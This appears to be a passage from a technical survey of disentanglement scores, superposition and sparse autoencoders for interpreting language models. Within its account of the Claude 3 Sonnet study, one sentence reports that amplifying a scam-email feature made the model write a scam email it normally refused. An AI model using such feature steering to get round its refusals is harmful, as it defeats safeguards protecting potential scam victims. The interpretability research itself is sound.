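On a synthetic data set such as dSprites, researchers know the position, size and shape of the object in every picture, so they can compare a code with those factors directly instead of judging traversals by eye. They have proposed several scores, which often disagree because they measure different properties. Most measure separation, but some measure only how well or how easily the factors can be recovered from the code as a whole. None measures whether a model uses its latents. The scores are only indirectly relevant to readability, because researchers can name a latent after the factor it matches.

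The film-review networks are small enough to score by hand. In Network A, one latent stores the sentiment $s$ and the other stores the tense $t$. Both factors are either +1 or −1. Network B stores the rotated pair $u$ and $v$. A third network, C, stores $2s+t$ in its first latent and leaves its second at zero. C's first latent has a different value (3, 1, −1 or −3) for each of the four kinds of review, but it mixes the two factors. We assume the four kinds are equally common.

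### Guessing the fixed factor

Higgins and colleagues introduced a classifier score together with the β-VAE. It works as follows:

1. Choose one factor at random, such as sentiment.
2. Draw pairs of inputs that agree on this factor and vary at random in the others.
3. Encode each pair, take the absolute difference in each latent, and average the differences over the pairs.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict from these averages which factor the pairs shared. The score is its accuracy on new examples.

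Locatello and colleagues average over 64 pairs for each example, then train on 10,000 examples and test on 5,000.

In Network A, fixing sentiment gives average differences of about (0, 1) and fixing tense gives about (1, 0), so the classifier is always right. In Network B, both choices give about (0.71, 0.71), so the classifier can only guess. Network C shows a weakness of the metric, because the classifier gets close to 100% even though a single latent holds both factors. Fixing sentiment gives about (1, 0) and fixing tense gives about (2, 0), so the classifier can tell the two apart by size.

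A code can also reach 100% even if it is missing a factor. If there are three factors and the code has clean latents for only two, the classifier can learn to predict that the pairs shared the third factor whenever neither latent's difference is zero. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score fixes both problems by giving the classifier only the index of the latent that varied least, relative to its usual variance. In Network C that is always the first latent, so the accuracy drops to 50%.

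### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues objected that both classifier scores depend on settings the experimenter has to choose. Their alternative, the *mutual information gap* (MIG), starts from $I(v_j; z_k)$, which measures how much latent $v_j$ reveals about factor $z_k$. For each factor it takes the difference between the most informative latent and the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy $H(z_k)$, the most that any latent could reveal:

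$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(z_k)}\Big(I(v_{j_k}; z_k) - \max_{j\neq j_k} I(v_j; z_k)\Big).$$

Here $K$ is the number of factors and $j_k$ is the most informative latent for factor $k$.

Sentiment has an entropy of one bit. Network A's first latent reveals all of it and the second reveals nothing, so the gap is 1. In Network B, $u$ reveals the sentiment whenever it isn't zero, which is half the time. The same is true of $v$, so each latent provides half a bit and the gap is 0. Network C scores 1 because its first latent reveals everything about both factors and its second reveals nothing.

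The MIG penalises a factor that occupies two latents but not a latent that holds two factors. This seems to matter for a pair of trained VAEs that Locatello and colleagues found. The second model's traversals look about as clean as the first's, arguably cleaner, but its MIG is only 0.33, compared with 0.66 for the first. A score that does penalise mixed latents gives the first model 0.77 and the second 0.94.

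### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

That other score comes from *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018), which splits the evaluation into three parts, usually abbreviated to DCI. *Disentanglement* is high if each latent captures at most one factor, *completeness* if each factor sits in a single latent, and *informativeness* if the code as a whole predicts the factors well.

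All three start with a *probe*, a small model that learns to predict each factor from the code. We then use the trained probe to build a matrix $R$, where $R_{ij}$ is the importance of latent $i$ for predicting factor $j$. If the probe is a lasso (a linear regression that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero), the importance is the absolute value of the weight. If it is a random forest (an average of many decision trees), the importance is the share of splits that use the latent.

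For disentanglement, we rescale each latent's importances to add up to 1 and measure how concentrated they are:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}.$$

With two factors the logarithms are to base 2. A latent with importances (1, 0) scores 1. One with (0.9, 0.1) scores

$$1 - (0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322) \approx 0.53,$$

and one with (0.5, 0.5) scores 0. The overall score $D$ is an average in which each latent's weight is its share of the total importance, so latents that predict nothing don't count.

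Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's importances across the latents, with logarithms to base $L$, the number of latents. Suppose a code stores size in one latent and spreads position evenly over four others. No latent mixes the two factors, so disentanglement is 1, but the completeness for position is only $1 - \log_5 4 \approx 0.14$. Completeness is more lenient for larger codes because the base of the logarithm grows with the number of latents. Adding 95 latents that do nothing raises the completeness for position to $1 - \log_{100} 4 \approx 0.70$.

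Low completeness isn't always a fault. Eastwood and Williams point out that a single latent with a normal prior can't accurately capture a circular factor, such as the direction an object faces. The β-VAE that stored rotation as a sine and a cosine would score lower on completeness, even though that is a sensible way to encode rotation.

One test of these scores used pictures of a teapot that varied in two angles and three colour components. With lasso probes, an ordinary VAE scored 0.67 for disentanglement and a β-VAE scored 0.66. With random forests, the same two codes scored 0.86 and 0.90. The choice of probe therefore affects both the scores and which model scores higher.

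### How hard the information is to extract

Informativeness depends on the probe even more directly, because a flexible probe can extract information that a linear one misses. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, turned this dependence into a fourth score, *explicitness*. They train a series of probes with increasing capacity, from $\kappa_1$ to $\kappa_T$, and plot each probe's error on new data. If $A$ is the area between this curve and its lowest value, then

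$$E = 1 - \frac{A}{\tfrac12(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell_b-\ell^*)},$$

where $\ell_b$ is the error of a trivial guess and $\ell^*$ is the best possible error. Explicitness is 1 if the weakest probe already does as well as any other, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line from $\ell_b$ to $\ell^*$. It needs to be read alongside informativeness, since a code of pure noise also gets 1. No probe does better on it than the weakest one.

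Explicitness, or how easily a probe can use the information in a code, depends on the type of probe. Eastwood and colleagues mixed the true factors of MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robot arm, almost evenly into every latent. With neural-network probes, the mixed code scored only 0.13 for disentanglement but 1.0 for both informativeness and explicitness. With random forests, explicitness fell to 0.72, because trees split on one latent at a time and have trouble undoing a linear mixture.

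Across 30 trained codes, explicitness correlated at 0.96 with performance on later tasks when the probes were neural networks. Disentanglement and completeness had much weaker correlations. But the tasks were to predict linear combinations of the factors, or whether a factor was above its median, using linear probes. This is close to what explicitness measures, so the choice of tasks explains part of the correlation.

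### The mean correlation coefficient

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) needs no probe. It computes the correlation between every factor and every latent, pairs each factor with a different latent so as to make the total as large as possible, and averages the absolute correlations of the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac1d \max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \big|\mathrm{Corr}(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)})\big|.$$

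Here $d$ is the number of factors, $\hat z$ is the code, and $\pi$ runs over the possible pairings. In Network B every correlation has size $1/\sqrt2$, so the MCC is about 0.71, which is easy to mistake for a decent result.

The table compares the scores on the three networks. It also includes $R^2$, the share of the factors' variance that a linear probe explains.

| Score | Network A | Network B | Network C |
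|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE classifier | 100% | 50% | near 100% |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disentanglement | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Completeness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Informativeness (tree probe) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $R^2$ (linear probe) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

### What a perfect score guarantees

Recovering the factors can mean more than one thing. Take a picture with position $h$ and size $r$:

- *Up to reordering and rescaling.* The code might be $(2r, -h)$. An MCC of 1 with ordinary (Pearson) correlations guarantees this. So do perfect disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness together, if the weakest probe is linear.
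- *Up to a smooth change of each coordinate.* The code might be $(r^3, \tanh h)$, where each latent is an invertible function of one factor. An MCC based on ranks (Spearman correlations) rewards this, and perfect disentanglement, completeness and informativeness guarantee it.
- *Up to any invertible linear mixture.* The code might be $(h+r, h-r)$. An $R^2$ of 1 requires no more than this, and neither do perfect informativeness and explicitness.

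Eastwood and colleagues proved the statements about the DCI scores for codes with as many latents as factors. Their proofs also require an importance measure that is zero only if the probe ignores the latent. Some popular measures fail this condition because they average over cases where a latent helps and cases where it hurts. The MIG and the β-VAE classifier guarantee none of the three kinds of recovery, as Network C shows.

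### Testing the scores on codes with known answers

Researchers often report a single high score as evidence that a method has recovered the factors. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear independent component analysis and causal representation learning, and found that 25 used MCC, nine used $R^2$ and two used DCI. To find out when these scores can be trusted, they computed the codes directly from the factors instead of training a network, so bad training could not be the cause of a wrong score. Most of the tests used 1,000 samples and five or ten factors.

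| Synthetic code | Example with factors $z_1$, $z_2$ |
|---|---|
| Rescaled copy of each factor | $2z_2,\ -z_1$ |
| Smooth function of each factor | $z_1^3,\ \tanh z_2$ |
| Linear mixture | $z_1+0.5z_2,\ 0.5z_1+z_2$ |
| Copies of only some factors | $z_1$ |
| Several copies of each factor | $z_1,\ -2z_1,\ z_2,\ 3z_2$ |
| One latent per factor, plus combinations | $\tanh z_1,\ z_2^3,\ z_1z_2$ |
| More linear mixtures than factors | four different sums of $z_1$ and $z_2$ |
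| Each factor split over its own latents | $\sin z_1,\ \cos z_1,\ \sin z_2,\ \cos z_2$ |
| Random numbers | unrelated to $z_1$ and $z_2$ |

### Correlated factors

When two factors are strongly correlated, any mixture of them resembles both, and this inflates the MCC. For the linear mixture $\hat z_1 = z_1 + \varepsilon z_2$ and $\hat z_2 = \varepsilon z_1 + z_2$, with $0 < \varepsilon < 1$, unit variances and a correlation of $\rho$ between the factors, the MCC is

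$$\frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this is 0.89 for uncorrelated factors and 0.99 for $\rho = 0.9$. It approaches 1 as $\rho$ does, even though the code always mixes the factors in the same way. In the experiments of Joshi and colleagues, the MCC of entangled codes reached 0.97.

The DCI disentanglement score stayed near zero for such codes. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative because the factors can still be recovered from the mixture, and the score can't distinguish such a code from one that has lost them. But a score near zero is correct for someone who wants one factor per latent. Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$ when factors are correlated, since correlation doesn't affect it here. But $R^2$ is 1 for both Network A and Network B, so it avoids the false positive only because it doesn't test separation.

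### Lost and redundant factors

A code that keeps one factor out of ten and discards the rest still has an MCC of 1.0, because the score averages only over factors matched to a latent. $R^2$ is better here because it falls to about the fraction of factors kept, as long as the factors are independent.

The results for DCI disentanglement are inconsistent. Joshi and colleagues state that the score stays perfect even when nine of ten factors are lost, and prove this for unlimited data. If no latent helps predict a factor, all of that factor's importances are zero, so the factor has no effect on the weighted average. Yet their experimental plots show the score falling steadily as factors are lost.

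How the importances are normalised may explain the difference. Eastwood and colleagues make each factor's importances add up to 1, as many tree-based probes do. If only one latent is left, it gets an importance of 1 for all ten factors, including the nine it can't predict, and its disentanglement is 0. Without normalisation, its importances are (1, 0, …, 0) and its disentanglement is 1. So a paper that reports this score should also state how it normalised the importances and report informativeness, which falls with or without normalisation.

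Leaving out a factor isn't always a loss. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit described by its temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$. Two laws connect these quantities:

$$R = R_0\big(1+\alpha(T-T_0)\big), \qquad V = IR.$$

An engineer can measure all four, but only two can vary freely. A code that contains just $T$ and $I$ therefore has all the information, but someone comparing it with the full list would conclude that two factors are missing. A model that hasn't learned Ohm's law might instead devote a latent to $V$, which would also be a correct feature. The right set of factors depends on the level of description the task requires, and it can't be determined from the code.

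The scores handle such redundancy only in simple cases. If the code drops a factor that is the cube of another, $R^2$ and DCI disentanglement stay close to 1, because the probe can compute the missing factor from the remaining one. If the dropped factor depends on two others jointly, as voltage does on current and resistance, every score the team tried treats it like any other factor. In principle, a flexible enough probe could learn the product $IR$, so the probes they used may be the limitation.

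Redundant factors can lower the score of a perfect code. If the factors $z_1$ and $z_1^3$ each have their own latent, a tree-based probe can predict either factor from either latent. It then spreads importance over both latents, so the disentanglement score falls below 1.

### More latents than factors

Adding latents can lower MCC and raise DCI disentanglement. When Joshi and colleagues split each factor over its own group of latents, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the groups still determined the factors completely. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1. When the latents were linear mixtures of the factors, however, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although every latent was still a mixture.

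### Random codes and large dictionaries

With few samples, even random numbers can get a high score. If a latent has nothing to do with a factor, their correlation over $n$ samples is still rarely exactly zero, and typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt n$. MCC looks for the best match among all $m$ latents, and the largest of $m$ such chance correlations is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

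Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with half as many latents as samples. DCI disentanglement rose moderately, while $R^2$ stayed near zero because it is computed on samples that the probe hasn't seen. They advise against trusting MCC if there is more than one latent for every ten samples.

That rule of thumb doesn't carry over well to large codes. The formula values they list correspond to ten latents, so a ratio of one half means only 20 samples. The formula gives 0.48 there, compared with a measured 0.83, and they attribute the gap to approximations that are poor for such small numbers. With 4,096 latents and 8,192 samples, the ratio is the same but the formula gives less than 0.05. The formula depends much more on the number of samples than on the number of latents, which enters only through its logarithm.

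Chance matches are still a risk with large dictionaries, because labelled examples are scarce. A sparse autoencoder trained on a language model learns a *dictionary* of directions, one for each latent, and can have tens of thousands of latents. If a researcher uses 200 labelled sentences to search 50,000 latents for the one that best matches a concept, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.33 by chance alone, compared with 0.15 for ten latents.

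Sparse latents can reach even higher correlations by chance than the formula predicts, because it assumes that correlations are roughly normally distributed. If the concept occurs in five of the 200 sentences and an unrelated latent is active in exactly two, the chance that both are among the five is about 1 in 2,000. When they are, the correlation is about 0.63, treating the latent as either on or off. Among 10,000 such latents, we would expect about five such matches.

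Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random code of the same size alongside the real score. For a dictionary, shuffling each latent's activations across the sentences would be better than drawing new random numbers, because shuffling preserves how rarely each latent is active. Researchers can also choose the matching latents on one half of the sentences and compute the correlations on the other half, which removes the advantage of searching through many candidates.

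## What changed when the idea was applied to trained language models?

Nobody has a list of the factors that generate ordinary text, and most researchers get a language model only after training, when it is too late to add a penalty that separates its latents. They have to look for separate features in the model's existing activations. Since 2022, many have also assumed that a layer represents far more features than it has neurons, in which case no choice of axes can give each feature its own coordinate. So they replaced the VAE with the sparse autoencoder and assumed that features are rarely active rather than that factors are independent, and both changes affect what "disentangled" can mean.

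### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Few neurons in a language model track a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to web servers). Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*, and call a neuron or latent *monosemantic* if it responds to one coherent concept. Rotated axes, as in Network B, can make neurons polysemantic, but rotating the axes back would fix that.

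*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied superposition, which no rotation can remove. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, and a layer can use these to store more than $n$ features. When one feature is active, others then appear slightly active too. This interference is uncommon if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

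Their toy network squeezes a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then tries to recover it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $b$ is a list of constants, and each column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$.

Suppose that a film review may mention a car chase, a song or a dog, and that a network has only two neurons to record this. It can store the three features along directions 120 degrees apart:

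$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of any two of them is $-\tfrac12$. If a review mentions only a car chase, the network stores $(1, 0)$. With $b = 0$, the read-out for each feature is its dot product with this vector. The read-outs are therefore 1, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and ReLU sets the two negative values to 0.

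| Features in the review | Stored vector | Read-out (chase, song, dog) |
|---|---|---|
| Car chase | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Song | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Dog | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| Car chase and song | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The code makes mistakes only when features occur together. If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, the total squared error averages $1.5p^2(1+p)$. A network that gives the car chase and the song a neuron each, and always guesses $p$ for the dog, averages $p(1-p)$. For $p = 0.05$ the two errors are about 0.004 and 0.048, and the triangle code does better as long as $p$ is below one third. Both neurons in the triangle code are polysemantic. The second, for example, is positive for songs and negative for dogs.

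Elhage and colleagues found such arrangements by training networks. A network with two dimensions and five features of varying importance stored only the two most important features if the features were usually active. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Another network learned to compute absolute values for more features than it had neurons, so superposition can support some computation as well as storage. But these networks were tiny and trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it's very unclear which results extend to real networks.

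"Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that superposition may be a major reason why disentangling generative models is hard. Earlier work on disentanglement assumed that a few important factors, such as an object's orientation, explain the data. But many rare factors might together matter just as much, and a model with too few latents to separate them could represent them in superposition instead.

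Training can also favour polysemantic neurons without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-or-off neuron and four features. Exactly one feature occurs at a time, and each is followed by its own next word. The training loss is the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct word. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model must split its probability among three words in the other cases, and the loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to two, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. From this argument and their failed attempts to train models with monosemantic neurons, they concluded that changing the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model, so they decomposed a trained model instead.

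### From pictures to activations

Researchers studied language models with *dictionary learning*, or sparse coding, which describes each data vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Olshausen and Field had already applied it to photographs of natural scenes in 1996 and obtained directions that resembled the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Templeton and colleagues point out that neurons were the sparse factors that explained the images in the original work, whereas in work on language models, neuron activations are the data and features are the factors that explain them.

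Researchers applied the idea to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, before they applied it to language models. Bricken and colleagues credit Faruqui and colleagues and Arora and colleagues with using sparse coding to find linear structure in word vectors. Subramanian and colleagues did the same with a sparse autoencoder. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, but used fewer directions than dimensions. In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported training a sparse autoencoder with more directions than dimensions on a small transformer.

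### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and computes $m$ latents, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. It then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + a_i), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

The encoder direction $e_i$ determines when latent $i$ is active, and the decoder direction $d_i$ is what it adds to the reconstruction. The constants $a_i$ and $c$ are learned too. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises the average of

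$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the latents tiny and the directions long.

With $\lambda = 0$ and $2n$ latents, the autoencoder could copy its input perfectly by using one latent for the positive part of each neuron and another for the negative part. The latents would then be no easier to read than the neurons. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active on each input but increases the error.

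The penalty also makes the active latents too small. If a latent should have the value $a$ along a direction of length 1, minimising $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$ gives $f = a-\lambda/2$. Templeton and colleagues believe this *shrinkage* significantly harms performance.

A rare concept has little effect on the average error, so a small dictionary has no latent for it. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept was, the larger the dictionary had to be before a feature for it appeared. A larger dictionary can also split one feature into several narrower ones.

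Later designs changed parts of this scheme:

- A *TopK* autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- *JumpReLU* sets a latent to zero if it is below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged.
- A *Matryoshka* autoencoder trains nested dictionaries together, so that the smallest must give a rough reconstruction by itself and the larger ones add detail.

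TopK and JumpReLU do not use the penalty that causes shrinkage. TopK also links the two fields. Bricken and colleagues mention that Makhzani and Frey had used it earlier to encourage sparsity and hence disentanglement.

### What the first large studies claimed

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and collected eight billion activation vectors from its 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on these vectors and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. They used case studies and human ratings to support their main claim, that the features are significantly more monosemantic than the neurons.

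One of the features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. The share is 98% where the feature is strongly active and only 25% where it is barely active. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder was not trained on the model's predictions. But several features respond to Arabic script, and this one is inactive on some instances of the prefix "al-", where another is active instead. Each of these features may be readable, but the concept would get a lower completeness score because it is spread across several latents.

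In parallel, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two models with more layers, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They worked mostly on the *residual stream*, a running total to which each layer adds its output. To measure readability, they had a language model describe each feature and then predict its activity from the description. On average, these predictions were more accurate for SAE features than for neurons, random directions or the directions found by principal or independent component analysis. But the advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer SAE features did little better than any alternative.

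To test whether the model uses the features, Cunningham and colleagues started with sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They replaced "Bob" with another name, recorded the features, and copied some of the recorded values into the computation for the original sentence. They needed to copy fewer SAE features than principal components to bring the output equally close to that of the changed sentence. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. They concluded that an unsupervised method can resolve superposition in language models. The comparison shows that SAE features isolate this behaviour better than principal components do, but not that they are the features the model stores.

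Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method scales by training dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving around 12 million that were active at least once.

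Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. One feature responded to both code with security flaws and abstract discussions of such flaws. Raising a feature for scam emails to ten times its usual maximum made the model write a scam email that it otherwise refused to write. Templeton and colleagues claimed to have shown that SAEs produce interpretable features for large models. They did not claim to have found all the features, and they think it quite likely that their dictionaries are orders of magnitude too small.

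### What happened to "disentangled"

Templeton and colleagues regard dictionary learning as part of the broader literature on disentanglement, but note that disentanglement work generally assumes at most as many factors as dimensions, whereas dictionary learning assumes more. Bricken and colleagues see a sharper conflict between the two. If a model is in superposition, forcing each dimension to carry one factor means discarding many features, and may cause training to entangle some of the others more strongly.

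Training a VAE shapes its latents, and its decoder has to use them to produce an image. Training an SAE doesn't change the language model, whose neurons remain just as polysemantic and which keeps computing without the autoencoder. "Disentangled" now describes a code for the model's activations, and showing that the model computes with anything like that code requires separate evidence.

Disentanglement scores all compare latents with known factors, but for text, researchers can label only the concepts they think of. A dictionary can therefore be disentangled with respect to a list of concepts that may leave out most of what the model represents.

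A layer with $n$ dimensions can't contain more than $n$ independent subspaces, so its activations can't meet the symmetry-based definition when they represent more features than dimensions. In the triangle example, removing the car chase from a review changes the dot product with the song direction by one half. The features can only be separated in the larger space of latents, after the encoder has filtered out this interference.

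Replacing an independence penalty with a sparsity penalty can reverse which features are favoured. Network A stores the four equally common film reviews as $(\pm1, \pm1)$. An SAE's latents can't be negative, so one dictionary has four directions of length 1: praise, complaint, past and present. Each review activates two latents, each with a value of 1, for a total of 2. Another dictionary has one direction, also of length 1, for each kind of review, such as praise in the past tense. Each review activates a single latent with a value of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the reviews perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the second, which has the smaller total. A penalty on total correlation instead favours sentiment and tense as separate axes.

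The latent for past-tense praise is monosemantic, since a person can describe it in a few words and predict when it will be active. But it is entangled with respect to sentiment and tense, because changing either of them switches the latent off. Calling a single latent monosemantic requires someone to judge whether a concept is coherent. Disentanglement is instead a property of a whole representation, relative to a set of factors, and most of the older definitions of it don't require that judgement.

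This example is an unfavourable case for sparsity, since every review has a sentiment and a tense. Concepts like car chases are usually absent, so most reviews contain at most one of them, and the sparse solution already gives each concept its own direction. Even so, real dictionaries may also combine concepts into single features. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics, where they might have expected one feature for the word and another for the subject. They acknowledge that the sparsity penalty may be too strong, but they suspect that the model itself represents some of these combinations directly.

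### When a sparse code is unique

Sparsity can determine the features where independence fails to, but only under certain conditions. *Compressed sensing*, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from a small number of measurements, makes them precise. Suppose we know all $m$ directions and that at most $k$ features are active at once. If two codes $f$ and $f'$ produce the same activation vector, then

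$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}(f_i-f'_i)\,d_i = 0.$$

At most $2k$ of the differences $f_i - f'_i$ are non-zero. So if every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent, all the differences must be zero and the two codes are the same. The *spark* of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set, so this condition is $\text{spark} > 2k$.

In the triangle, any two directions are independent, but all three add up to zero. The spark is therefore 3, which guarantees a unique code if only one feature is active. With two active features the guarantee fails, because a car chase plus a song gives the same vector as a dog with a value of −1. Forbidding negative values rules out this alternative, so the code is unique again.

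Even when the answer is unique, it may be hard to find. The read-out gave 0.5 each for the car chase and the song when both values were 1, and no choice of $e_i$ and $a_i$ would be right both for every feature on its own and for every pair. Exact recovery is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model cannot use, whereas an SAE is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers.

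Recovery needs few dimensions relative to the number of features. Elhage and colleagues cite a result that the number of dimensions $n$ must be at least proportional to $k\log(m/k)$, where $m$ is the total number of features and $k$ is the number active at once. With 300 active features, going from one million features to 34 million raises this minimum by only about 43%.

But an SAE also has to learn the directions, which requires data with enough different combinations of features. Suppose every review that mentions a dog also mentions a child, and both features always have the same strength $s$. The activations then contain only $s(d_1+d_2)$, so any other pair of directions with the same sum fits just as well, as does a single latent for "dog and child". If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the single latent has a value of about $1.41s$, whereas two separate latents add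 up to $2s$, so the sparsity penalty favours merging them. To separate the features, the autoencoder needs some reviews that mention a dog without a child, not just more reviews of the same kind.

The language model may also have merged the features itself. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on pairs of features that were always active together, though with unrelated strengths. When the features were not sparse enough to all fit, the networks stored the combination $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ for a pair of features $a$ and $b$ and dropped their difference, which no decomposition of the activations can recover.

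### An attempt to join the two theories

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) connect compressed sensing with the identifiability theory behind the dispute over VAEs. In their model, $m$ factors produce each input through an invertible, possibly nonlinear function. A network learns to classify the inputs using weighted sums of the activations in a layer of $n$ neurons. The true label probabilities depend on weighted sums of the factors, and $r$ of these sums are linearly independent.

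If $n$ is at least $r$, Zhou and Klindt prove that every network with the lowest possible loss represents the factors linearly, at least in the part of the layer that affects its output. The labels thus rule out the curved mixtures that unlabelled pictures allow. Linear mixtures remain possible, so Network B would do as well as Network A. Zhou and Klindt give two sets of assumptions that remove this last ambiguity:

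- *One neuron per factor.* The layer has exactly as many neurons as there are factors, the activations can't be negative, and training keeps them small. The factors are non-negative and follow exponential distributions within each class. Each neuron then encodes a single factor.
- *More factors than neurons.* At most $k$ factors are active at once, and the labels depend on them only through a set of measurements whose spark is greater than $2k$. The trained layer preserves the same distinctions as those measurements, so its activations determine the factors uniquely.

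They use the second case to explain why SAEs succeed. In simulations, a sparse decoder that learned from the true factors recovered them almost perfectly, while an ordinary linear decoder did not. Unsupervised dictionary learning, which is closer to what an SAE does, reached a mean correlation coefficient of about 0.86 when only one factor was active at a time, and less when more were active. This shortfall is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a unique code once the directions are known but not that an autoencoder will learn them. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that sparse dictionary learning can "perfectly recover individual latents".

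Zhou and Klindt prove that the best representation is generally nonlinear if the layer has fewer than $r$ neurons. That could be a problem for any method that looks for fixed directions. But the proof assumes that the factors fill a region of space, which they can't do if only a few are ever active at once. So the theorem doesn't cover the case where a strictly sparse set of factors is too large for its layer.

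Zhou and Klindt also tested on real networks the prediction that, if clean units correspond to true factors, a clean unit in one network should have a close match in another. The correlation between a unit's cleanness and the quality of its best match was positive for all twelve ordered pairs of four vision models, and weaker for three small language models. Between the neurons of two macaques, it was positive in both directions but not statistically significant ($p = 0.10$ and $0.31$). The results fit the theory, but units that respond to something simple and common might well score highly on both measures even if the theory were wrong. Zhou and Klindt consider the biggest gap to be whether real data have true sparse factors at all, which they suspect may be a philosophical question.

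## Do the features keep known concepts apart in a language model?

To test a dictionary on a real language model, researchers choose a few concepts they can label, such as the tense of a sentence or the country a city is in. They check whether a single feature tracks each concept, and whether changing that feature changes the concept in the model's output without changing the others. Sparse autoencoders tend to do better at tracking concepts than at changing them one at a time.

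### Probing with a few latents

A probe trained on a whole activation vector can show that information about a concept is present, but not whether a few coordinates hold it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) therefore used *k-sparse probes*, linear classifiers that use at most $k$ coordinates. With $k = 1$, the probe is a threshold on one neuron or latent.

In Network A, a 1-sparse probe for sentiment classifies all four film reviews correctly. In Network B, every threshold on a single latent gets at least one review wrong, because a zero can mean either praise or complaint, so the probe needs two latents ($k = 2$).

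Choosing the best coordinates is hard because there are nearly $10^{16}$ ways to pick five neurons from 4,096. A common shortcut is to rank the neurons by how much their average activation differs between texts with and without the concept, keep the top $k$, and train the probe on those. Gurnee and colleagues also used an exact search for small $k$.

Researchers probed seven language models for more than 100 concepts and found, for example, single neurons that were active almost only on French text. Setting one such neuron to zero raised prediction loss on French by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. Two neurons can therefore track a concept about equally well even though their models depend on them to very different degrees.

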